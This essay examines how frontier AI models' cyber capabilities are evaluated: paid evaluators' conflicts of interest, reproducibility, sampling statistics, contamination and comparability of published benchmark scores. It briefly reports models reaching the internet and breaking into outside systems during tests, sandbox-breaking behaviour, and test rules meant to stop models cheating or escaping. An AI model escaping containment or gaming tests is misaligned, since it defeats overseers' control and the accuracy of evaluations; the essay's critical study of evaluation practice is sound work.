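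Irregular also recommends safeguards to developers after testing their models, according to The Indian Express, and Nevo told Globes that the company was improving models' defensive capabilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". Irregular could therefore test a safeguard it had proposed or a model it had helped to train. If the training used exercises similar to Irregular's tests, it could also inflate the models' scores. Globes does not say which models were involved or whether Irregular keeps the two kinds of work apart.

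Gray Swan, another venture-funded firm that evaluates AI security, also sells software that protects AI systems in use. When Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new funding, it advertised that 11 recent system cards had cited it. A mention in a system card can therefore be very valuable to an evaluator, beyond the fee for the test. Among other evaluators, METR, which tests how well models work autonomously, is a non-profit, and Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

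### When two evaluators share an author

Two evaluators can each be independent of the developer but not of each other. AISI, for example, built its harder CTF tasks partly with Irregular. If their tasks share a design flaw that hides a model's ability at some kind of attack, both evaluators will miss that ability, which statisticians call *correlated error*. Their matching reports that the model is weak at that kind of attack should not count as two separate findings.

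Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if they share tasks, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in those tasks makes both miss it, the chance that both miss it rises to about 11%, even though each evaluator's own chance is still 20%. A reader who treated the two results as separate would underestimate the chance that both missed the capability by almost a factor of three.

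The real figure for AISI and Irregular is unknown and depends on what they share. If they use tasks by the same author but different harnesses and budgets, a fault in one evaluator's harness will not affect the other's result. AISI's Zero Energy range is probably a better check on Irregular's findings than the CTFs are.

Anthropic's use of SOLVE creates a similar but weaker link. If the scale overrates the difficulty of some type of task, Anthropic and Irregular will both overrate a model that solves it. Irregular writes that its early methods quickly became the standard for evaluating previous generations of models. A common standard makes results easier to compare, but any mistake in it affects everyone who uses it.

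### Why payment might bias a result

The usual worry about paid evaluators rests on four premises:

1. The evaluator wants more work from the developer.
2. The developer prefers some findings to others.
3. The developer can act on that preference when it decides whom to hire next.
4. The evaluator has enough discretion to change a result without anyone noticing.

If all four are true, findings will tend to drift towards what the developer wants, even if nobody lies.

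A commercial evaluator probably wants repeat business, which may bias it toward the result the developer prefers. That preference is hard to predict in cyber evaluations because either a low or a high score can suit the developer. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every score in the same direction. For example, Irregular's cautious conclusion about Astra could be a sign of independence, since OpenAI had claimed more, or it could have suited OpenAI if the company wanted to reassure ordinary customers.

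Developers can choose their own evaluators, but few organisations can do the work, so it is hard for a developer to threaten an evaluator with replacement. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, told CNBC that Irregular is one of the few with the skills to help developers test at the highest level, as Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* reports.

The premise about discretion seems the strongest of the four. If a model has a 3% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an evaluator who allows ten attempts will see at least one success about 26% of the time, and one who allows fifty will see one about 78% of the time. Both limits are easy to defend, so an evaluator under pressure could pick the convenient one without feeling dishonest. The choice is harder to spot when the published report omits the number of attempts, as Irregular's report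 on Astra did.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The argument is plausible, and the best evidence on the size of the bias comes from a field experiment on pollution audits, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The average reported fee was about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of a proper audit for most of the factories. The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

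The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied each auditor's pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, with pay ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

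Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such false reports, a drop of 23 percentage points. The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found more honest reporting under the changed incentives, so the problem wasn't just a few dishonest auditors. The way developers pay Irregular can therefore be a concern even if everyone who works there is honest.

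Gujarat already required factory auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator remove auditors for false reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends similar rotation because it can stop an evaluator from growing too familiar with a developer. In Gujarat, however, rotation did not stop false reporting while the factory still chose and paid the auditor.

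As in Gujarat, the tested party in AI evaluation chooses and pays the tester, and outsiders can rarely check the result. The size of the effect does not carry over, though, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The auditors there often charged too little to do the job at all, whereas Irregular publishes specific findings about flaws in real products, which would be hard to produce without doing the tests. The factories also all wanted a reading under a fixed limit. A cyber test has no such limit, and the result a developer prefers may change from one model to the next.

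The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it could not isolate the effect of central payment or of either other measure. The researchers argue that the measures depend on one another. A factory could regain influence over its auditor through a private payment if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. This suggests that paying AI evaluators from a central fund would achieve much less if developers could still choose among them.

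Copying the whole system would be difficult. Random assignment requires a pool of evaluators who can do the same job, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A repeat check seems feasible for a sample of tasks, but the developer would have to agree to give a second team the same checkpoint with the same access.

### Three replies

An evaluator that shaded its findings would lose credibility if anyone found out. This is a real incentive to report accurately, but discovery is unlikely when the tasks are secret and nobody repeats the test. The incentive also depends on whose opinion matters to the firm. In Gujarat, the factories did the hiring, so a reputation for leniency was valuable. In the summer of 2026, the press reported that models had reached the internet and broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests, and Nevo said the bad publicity had done the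 company no damage. These were failures of containment and nobody accused Irregular of false findings, so the episode is only weak evidence, but it suggests that public criticism may not drive away many of an evaluator's clients.

Having several rival clients should also help, since no single developer can dictate terms and each would object if the firm favoured another. This works fairly well against favouritism but less well against interests the developers share, such as keeping embarrassing details private. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the summer incidents, Irregular told its clients in late July and each disclosed the matter separately. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The Gujarat audits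 are a further reason for doubt. An audit team there could serve up to 15 factories a year, so many auditors probably had several clients, yet false reporting was common.

The best argument for ties between an evaluator and a developer is that they bring access. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI can test only what OpenAI releases, often with the safeguards on. A firm that OpenAI trusts may get an unreleased, helpful-only version, and its result may be more informative even after some allowance for bias. I would accept a slight loss of independence in order to test the right model. But cooperation doesn't require payment. Some of OpenAI's assessors turn the money down, and AISI gets access to unreleased models as a government body, though they all still depend on the developer's willingness to grant access.

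### Dependence on goodwill

In their survey of the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes funding", which creates potential conflicts of interest. They also report that participation is voluntary and that only a few developers take part extensively. Contracts are usually confidential and differ between engagements, and system cards sometimes omit the evaluator's methods or even its name.

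METR had also said earlier, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its future as an evaluator depended partly on whether AI companies were keen to work with it and would give it the access it needed.

The survey by Brundage and colleagues describes the conditions in which bias could arise but does not measure bias. Several of its authors work for organisations that stand to gain from more outside auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. The lead author, OpenAI's former policy chief, released the paper alongside the launch of his non-profit, which promotes such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). These interests are a reason to read the recommendations with some care, though the survey's description of the conditions for bias fits OpenAI's own account of its contracts.

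Brundage and colleagues also draw a warning from financial auditing. They link failures like those at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed or ignored major fraud, to auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier models can hardly avoid depending on a few clients too, because there are so few developers.

One paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

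Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting funds, distributing them and selecting qualified evaluators as separate design problems. This separation fits the Gujarat reform, in which the source of funding was only one part. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should rely on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board.

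Evaluators have also begun to organise. Brundage and colleagues count the founding of the AI Evaluator Forum as a positive development, though they still describe standards in the field as nascent. A standard written by evaluators could commit its signatories to disclose who paid them and who approved the text of their reports. A developer that disliked the terms could still refuse access or hire a firm that had not signed.

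## Whether a cyber result can be reproduced

The repeat checks in Gujarat caught false reports because an engineer could return to the same factory and take the same reading. A similar check on a cyber result can take three forms. A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again with the same test. It is *reproducible* if another team gets it with the same tasks, model and settings. A *replication* uses a different test to see whether it leads to the same conclusion.

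These checks expose different faults. A result that its own team can't repeat may have been luck. If the team can repeat it but others can't reproduce it, the team probably made a mistake or left something out of its write-up. A failed replication may mean only that the conclusion was too broad for the test. Irregular's work on Astra was a replication because the firm used its own tasks, and the results only partly supported OpenAI's account.

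The kind of test limits which checks are possible.

| Kind of test | Can the same team repeat it? | Can another team reproduce it? | Can a different test replicate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CTFs and known-flaw benchmarks | Yes | Yes, with access to the model and the settings | Yes |
| Private CTFs | Yes | Only if the owner shares the tasks | Yes |
| Cyber ranges | Yes, though long runs limit the number of attempts | Only if the builder shares the range | Partly, since ranges differ in size and defences |
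| Searches for unknown flaws | Only with a saved copy of the target | Rarely, once the flaw is public | Yes, on other products |

People can repeat or reproduce a cyber result only if the developer still has the checkpoint and will let them use it. Once the developer deletes it, outsiders can only test a later model, and that can't show whether the original score was right.

### Running the same test twice

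Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point diverge. In a long hacking task, one different command early on can lead to a different line of attack. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*, but they can't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on multi-step tasks outside cyber. Scores from single runs of the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature zero. If a developer runs each model only once, a three-point improvement might be due to chance.

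An overall success rate can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual results change. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an AI system could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, then repeated the test under identical settings. The success rate went from 56% to 52%, but 18 of the 100 results changed, with 11 flaws reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Readers can put some trust in the overall rate, but not in a claim that the model can or can't reproduce a particular flaw if that claim rests on one attempt.

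Some of this variation could come from the grader. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of mobile app security, rules that out by scoring both attempts at each task with the same automatic checks. Exploits still often worked on one attempt and not the other. Attacks on an app's server were more repeatable than attacks between two apps on a phone, where timing and setup varied from one attempt to the next. The number of attempts an evaluator needs therefore depends on the kind of attack.

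There is much less evidence on whether two teams get the same cyber score. The closest attempt is a joint exercise by AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three ran two openly available models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Because they began from a common setup and then each changed different settings, the exercise is better evidence on which settings matter than on whether two institutes would get the same score. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 39.

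### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model breaks through a cyber range in three attempts out of ten. Its observed success rate is 30%, but a model with quite a different underlying rate could easily have produced the same count. A *Wilson interval* turns the count into a range of plausible rates, and it copes with small samples better than the usual plus-or-minus formula. For an observed rate *p* over *n* attempts, its ends are

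(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60%. If a rival model succeeds six times in ten, its range is about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap heavily, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether the models differ. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often chance would split the nine successes in the twenty attempts at least as unevenly as three and six if the models were equally good. This probability, called the *p-value*, is about 0.37, or more than a third of the time. Ten attempts each therefore can't show that the rival is better or that the models are equal.

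More attempts would help if the observed rates stayed at 30% and 60%:

| Attempts per model | Range for 30% observed | Range for 60% observed | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 39% to 78% | 0.11 |
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 42% to 75% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 46% to 72% | Below 0.01 |

Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as good evidence of a difference, which might suggest that 30 attempts are enough. But an evaluator can't count on observing exactly 30% and 60%. If those are the true rates, 30 attempts each will give a p-value below 0.05 only slightly more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs about

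[1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

attempts per model. Fisher's test is more cautious than this formula, so with that test the number is closer to 50.

Fifty attempts take much less time and labor for a short CTF than for the longest tests. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in all, so fifty in a row would take about 85 days. A developer could run them in parallel, but experts would still have to supervise and check them. OpenAI describes one success on each of its two targets, which gives almost no information about how often Astra would succeed.

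### Why more attempts can't replace more tasks

All these calculations concern a single task. A benchmark score is an average over many, and the evaluator could have picked others. Running the same tasks again reduces the uncertainty from the model's luck but does nothing about the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If an evaluator draws *T* tasks at random from a wider collection and makes *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

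(variance between tasks)/*T* + (average variance within a task)/(*T* × *k*).

Only the part on the right shrinks as *k* grows.

Suppose a model's average success rate across a collection of tasks is 50%, and its rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If an evaluator tests it on ten of those tasks, with ten attempts at each, the score has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points either way. Unlimited attempts at the same ten tasks would reduce the margin only to about 22 points, while using the original hundred attempts on a hundred different tasks would reduce it to about 10.

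In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, which fits this pattern. The pattern also affects how far Astra's 59% average on CyScenarioBench can be generalised. The test has only ten scenarios, so extra attempts would give a more precise estimate of Astra's average on those ten but little information about other attacks.

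The number of tasks can be misleading. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how compiled software operates without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, its 262 challenges derive from just 19 programs, built in different ways. A model that is good at one program will probably do well on many of that program's variants, so the set provides less information than 262 unrelated challenges would.

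Uncertainty about the choice of tasks disappears if a claim is only about the tasks in the test. Some of it also cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks, because a hard task is usually hard for both. For broader claims, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a statistical method in February 2026. NIST uses it to estimate a model's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a benchmark and to separate the sources of variation, including how hard each question is. It tried the method on 22 models and three general benchmarks, none of them about cyber. But no formula can fully correct for experts choosing the tasks by hand, since those tasks may differ from real attacks in ways that can't be seen in the scores.

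### Public tests leak and private tests need trust

Steps that reduce contamination, where test tasks or their solutions end up in a model's training data, often make a result harder to reproduce. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a public test and check it for broken tasks or grading errors, but the tasks and people's solutions to them spread across the internet, where developers collect training data. Private tasks are less likely to leak this way, but outsiders have to rely on the owner's account of almost everything about them.

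Even private tasks can be contaminated if they use old software with published flaws. In the ExploitBench run described earlier, the task concerned one known flaw in an old version of V8, and Astra succeeded by recalling another. A private task built on the same version would have had the same problem, even if its solution had never leaked.

OpenAI says its ExploitBench results "may be artificially inflated". Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, which could reflect either great skill or recall of flaws from its training data. On the replacement tasks, which use only flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff, Astra still ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That is fairly good evidence that recall doesn't explain the whole improvement.

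But the replacement set is internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it. It will also become outdated, because a later model's training data may include the same flaws. OpenAI would then have to write new tasks for each generation of models, and a higher score might only mean that the new tasks were easier. SRE-Bench, a public benchmark, uses privately developed programs to reduce the risk that models have already seen the flaws, but later models may still see its tasks in training.

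A developer may also change a public test before using it. SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines, comes with a public grader. OpenAI used that grader for GPT-5.6 Sol, then decided it couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause. For Astra, OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work, and suggested the change to the benchmark's maintainers. The new grader may well be better, but an outsider who ran the public version might get a different score even if neither team made a mistake.

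A trusted body could hold the tasks and run them on everyone's models. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026, testing models on data that developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme begins with models that handle images and text, not with cyber capabilities. Such a body would control contamination and treat all developers alike, but readers would still have to trust it. It could reduce the need for trust by publishing each set of tasks after retiring it, so that other teams could check old results.

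### Why discoveries in real software expire

A flaw found in a real product can no longer test discovery once the maintainers publish a fix. The flaw then remains only in old versions, and a model that attacks one of those is working on an N-day.

Evaluators can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely, because that would leave the product's users exposed. They usually withhold the product's name until a patch is out, as OpenAI and Irregular did with Astra. Until then, outsiders can't rerun the search because they don't know the target, though a second evaluator could repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. After disclosure, a newer model might recall the flaw rather than find it.

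With a saved copy of the software, another team can check at any time that the exploit works. It can also rerun the original checkpoint without disclosures made after training affecting the result, as long as the test environment has no internet access. This is a strong reason for developers to keep old checkpoints. The same test isn't a fair measure of later models, which may have trained on those disclosures, and even an unchanged copy of the test gets easier over time. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that runs in June and September are not comparable, even on the same saved version of the benchmark. Irregular therefore recommends testing models at the same time and publishing the date with the score.

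### What another team would need to know

To rerun a cyber test, another team would need the following from the report, or from the evaluator in private:

- the exact checkpoint, and which safeguards were switched on;
- the harness and its version, with the prompts and tools;
- the reasoning effort, temperature and other settings that control randomness;
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and whether the model had internet access;
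- the tasks and their versions, including any that the evaluator removed;
- the grader, and the model behind it if it uses one;
- the result of every run, including runs that the evaluator threw out because something broke.

Omitting small details of a test can make its result hard to reproduce or interpret. In the joint exercise, one model did worse at higher temperatures and the other barely changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that the two models differed in other settings that limit a model's choice of words, in which case reporting the temperature alone would not have been enough. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. An evaluator could reasonably keep or exclude those tasks, and readers can't interpret the score without knowing which the evaluator did.

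A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, with the version of the test environment, the network rules, the model and safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence. Clients could then find out later whether a faulty setup affected their tests. The record would also help another team repeat the tests.

Several groups have tried to standardise what evaluators do and report, but their guidance fits cyber poorly. The best-developed checklist is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). They say extending it to cyber would be "relatively straightforward", but nobody seems to have published a cyber version. STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not the quality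 of the test itself.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which it describes as preliminary and voluntary guidance, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and AI agents. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten jurisdictions that includes AISI and CAISI, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* tells evaluators to check whether they have enough test items to detect a difference, and to record each change they make to a test, with the reason and the effect. Nearly every cyber test in this field is a test of AI agents, which *Best Practice* leaves outside its scope, although it says many of its practices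 also apply to them.

### Scoring the Astra system card

The table rates the cyber section of the GPT-6 Astra system card against STREAM, to give a rough idea of how much a frontier developer reports. It covers the items that matter most for rerunning an evaluation or interpreting its result. The ratings are judgements based on the card's text.

| What STREAM asks for | What the cyber section gives | Rating |
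|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat the test relates to | The definition of Critical, with attack scenarios elsewhere in the card | Stated |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | No cut-off scores for any cyber test | Missing |
| Number of items | Given for every set except the new V8 tasks | Mostly stated |
| Type of item and scoring | Clear descriptions of most tests | Mostly stated |
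| Model used for automatic grading | AI graders in two tests, neither named | Missing |
| Exact model version | "Astra", with no checkpoint identified | Missing |
| Safeguards active during the test | No information | Missing |
| Elicitation | Detailed for the expert-led tests, thin for the benchmarks | Partly stated |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Attempts given for some tests, no margins of error | Partly stated |
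| Human baseline, or a reason for having none | Neither, but scores for GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison | Partly stated |
| Conclusion, and its link to the evidence | A clear verdict, with little on how each test counted towards it | Partly stated |
| Findings that would overturn the conclusion | None | Missing |

OpenAI explains the tests better than the conditions under which Astra was tested. A competent team could download ExploitGym and understand what counts as success, but it wouldn't know which checkpoint to request, whether to turn the safeguards off, or how many tokens to allow, since OpenAI says it capped the tokens but doesn't give the limit.

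OpenAI reports more in the same card's biology section, which gives a warning level for each test and often says when a score came from a helpful-only model. OpenAI can't easily defend leaving cut-off scores out of the cyber section as a security measure. Without them, a reader can't tell whether any benchmark result could have changed the Critical verdict.

OpenAI has a better reason to withhold product names and the details of unpatched flaws. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in such cases the developer should give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. They also acknowledge that others may be unable to rerun an evaluation, even with a very detailed report, if the model, harness or tasks are private.

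A cyber version of STREAM would need some items that the original lacks. Evaluators would have to give the version and settings of the target software and say whether the model had internet access. They would also have to date each run and list the flaws already public on that day.

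## When two developers' published scores can be compared

A report detailed enough for another team to rerun a test also lets readers check whether a rival's score came from the same kind of test. This matters more now that developers report some of the same benchmarks. Anthropic added ExploitGym to its cyber tests with Claude Opus 5, alongside ExploitBench, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has results on both. But two developers can run quite different tests under one name. Before comparing their scores, a reader should check that they used the same:

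- version of the tasks, and the same subset of them;
- metric;
- number of attempts per task;
- harness and tools;
- token budget;
- reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks;
- safeguard settings and treatment of refusals;
- grader.

Each developer should also name the exact checkpoint it tested. A comparison can still be useful when the two tests differ. A reader can sometimes work out whether the difference raises or lowers a score, and a large gap between the scores may be more than the difference can explain.

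### Different tasks under the same name

CVE-Bench consists of 40 web applications with known flaws. A model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as reading private files or gaining extra privileges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on only 34 of the 40, because the company had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own systems. Suppose a model solves 30 of those 34, or 88%. On the full set it could score anywhere from 75% to 90%, depending on how it did on the other six. A rival's score on all 40 could differ from OpenAI's by several points for this reason alone, though there is no sign that OpenAI left out hard tasks on purpose.

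OpenAI also used the harder of CVE-Bench's two prompts, which describes the model's job in general terms but not the flaw. The model had no source code and had to probe each application remotely. A developer that used the easier prompt would probably get a higher score from the same model.

ExploitGym has changed size. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 898 flaws, while OpenAI's card for Astra lists 869: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The 29 missing tasks can change a score only slightly. A model that solved 300 of the 898 would score 33.4%, and on the smaller set it would score between 31.2% and 34.5%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it had solved.

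A change in the rules may matter more. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline for the whole run and stops it from installing software packages. OpenAI says this makes it harder to cheat or escape the test environment. It could also lower the score of a model that would otherwise have downloaded a useful tool.

OpenAI's results suggest that ExploitGym scores from different months aren't comparable. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. In November 2026, OpenAI reported 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security. Such a large drop in exploit-writing ability would be surprising in a newer model trained for security work. A stricter version of the test seems the likelier explanation, though OpenAI may also have changed the token limit or the reasoning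 effort.

Replacing the tasks can have a much larger effect. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws to avoid contamination, Astra scored 39.0%, down from 100% on the public version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. noze attributes the whole drop to the newer flaws, but some of it may come from a difference in metrics. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any code on the target, while the public score also gives credit for partial progress and combines several attempts.

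### Different metrics for the same runs

The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted cyber model of April 2026, and reports its results as odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. A model that solves 80% of tasks has odds of 4, and one that solves 90% has odds of 9, so a success rate one-eighth higher more than doubles the odds. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), uses the amount of simulated money stolen as its main measure. A model could score well by breaking a few high-value contracts and failing on most of the rest. Epoch AI converted both sets of results to success rates before using them.

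Developers can also describe the same gap between two scores in several ways. In November 2026, Anthropic tested two of its models on 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 therefore scored 8.3 percentage points higher, which is a relative increase of 10.2%, and missed 44% fewer flaws. All three figures are correct, so a reader should go back to the two scores.

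ExploitBench has a more complicated metric. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, and for each one the model can earn up to 16 flags for showing how far its attack has got. The flags fall into five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code;
2. making the engine crash or misbehave visibly;
3. gaining limited ways to read and change the engine's memory;
4. learning where things sit in memory, and reading and changing any of it;
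5. taking control of the program and running arbitrary code.

OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw, counts the distinct flags it earns across all five, and divides by 16. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the flaw counts as 16 out of 16. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

Suppose a model's five attempts at one flaw earn 4, 6, 4, 16 and 5 flags, with the 16 coming from arbitrary code execution. OpenAI's method pools the flags from all five attempts and gives a score of 100%. Averaging the attempts, as Epoch AI does, gives 35 flags out of a possible 80, or 44%. Pooling can also give a higher score than the best single attempt. If one attempt earns four flags and another earns four different ones, the pooled score is eight, even though no attempt earned more than four.

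OpenAI changed this metric between its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card to match the benchmark's public leaderboard more closely. It updated the systems that run the test at the same time. OpenAI says scores rose slightly overall, so a small improvement from the older card to the newer one may not reflect a difference between the models.

### The mathematics of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

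1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 72% in 12 attempts and 81% in 16. A developer that reports pass@16 would therefore appear to be ahead of one that reports pass@12, even if both tested identical models.

OpenAI's CTF results for GPT-5.5 raise this problem. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each task and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. If the best set means the 12 most favourable of the 16 attempts, then one success in any of the 16 counts as a pass, and the result is really pass@16. The wording could also mean a stricter measure.

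There is a standard way to estimate pass@*k* from a larger number of attempts without favouring the model. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in 16 attempts, pass@12 for that task is 1 − 455/1820, or 75%. Choosing the best 12 attempts would make it 100%.

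When one developer reports pass@1 and another reports pass@12, a reader can use the formula to convert the first score into pass@12 for a single task. The formula doesn't work on a benchmark average, because the average doesn't show how the model's chance of success varies from task to task. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| Model's chance on each attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
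|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 41% | 72% | 81% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Certain on half the tasks, hopeless on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two models tie at pass@1, but at pass@12 one solves nearly every task and the other still solves half. Extra attempts raise the score only on tasks that a model solves sometimes, rather than always or never. A pass@1 of 50% is therefore compatible with any pass@12 from 50% to almost 100%. Similarly, a pass@12 of 90% could come from a model with a pass@1 anywhere between 17% and 90%.

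The number of attempts allowed can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first model leads by 50% to 20% at pass@1 but trails by 50% to 93% at pass@12.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI summarises in its card, show how much a model's chance of success can vary between tasks. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 66.7% and a pass@5 of 90.5%. If it had had the same chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 99.6%. The gap was larger for GPT-5.4, which had a pass@1 of 52.4% and a pass@5 of 71.4%, where equal chances would have given 97.6%. GPT-5.5 ranked first by pass@5 but second by pass@1 among the models AISI had tested. The margins of error were 13 to 20 percentage points either way, so that change in rank could be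 luck.

OpenAI's results on its own cyber ranges are ambiguous in a similar way. OpenAI gives a model 16 trials at each of 15 scenarios and records a pass if any trial succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 scenarios, but under this rule a model with only a 5% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario 56% of the time. When GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's ranges, AISI reported one success in ten attempts, which shows how often the model succeeded. The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, so that anyone can calculate the metric they need.

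### Harness, tokens and effort

OpenAI rebuilt the setup for its CTF tests after its o3 model. Epoch AI treats results from the old and new setups as two separate benchmarks, even though the company and the kind of task are the same. Comparing scores from two companies' setups calls for at least as much caution. ExploitBench's public results, for example, include runs with and without "nudging", a form of extra prompting, and Epoch AI uses the better result for each flaw.

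Using the same harness for every model keeps the test conditions constant, but that harness may suit one developer's model better than another's, perhaps because that model was trained with similar tools. Letting each developer use its best harness gives a better idea of what an attacker could get from each model, but the score then also reflects how much work the developer put into its harness. Testing every model both ways would show how much of a gap in scores comes from the harness, but would roughly double the cost.

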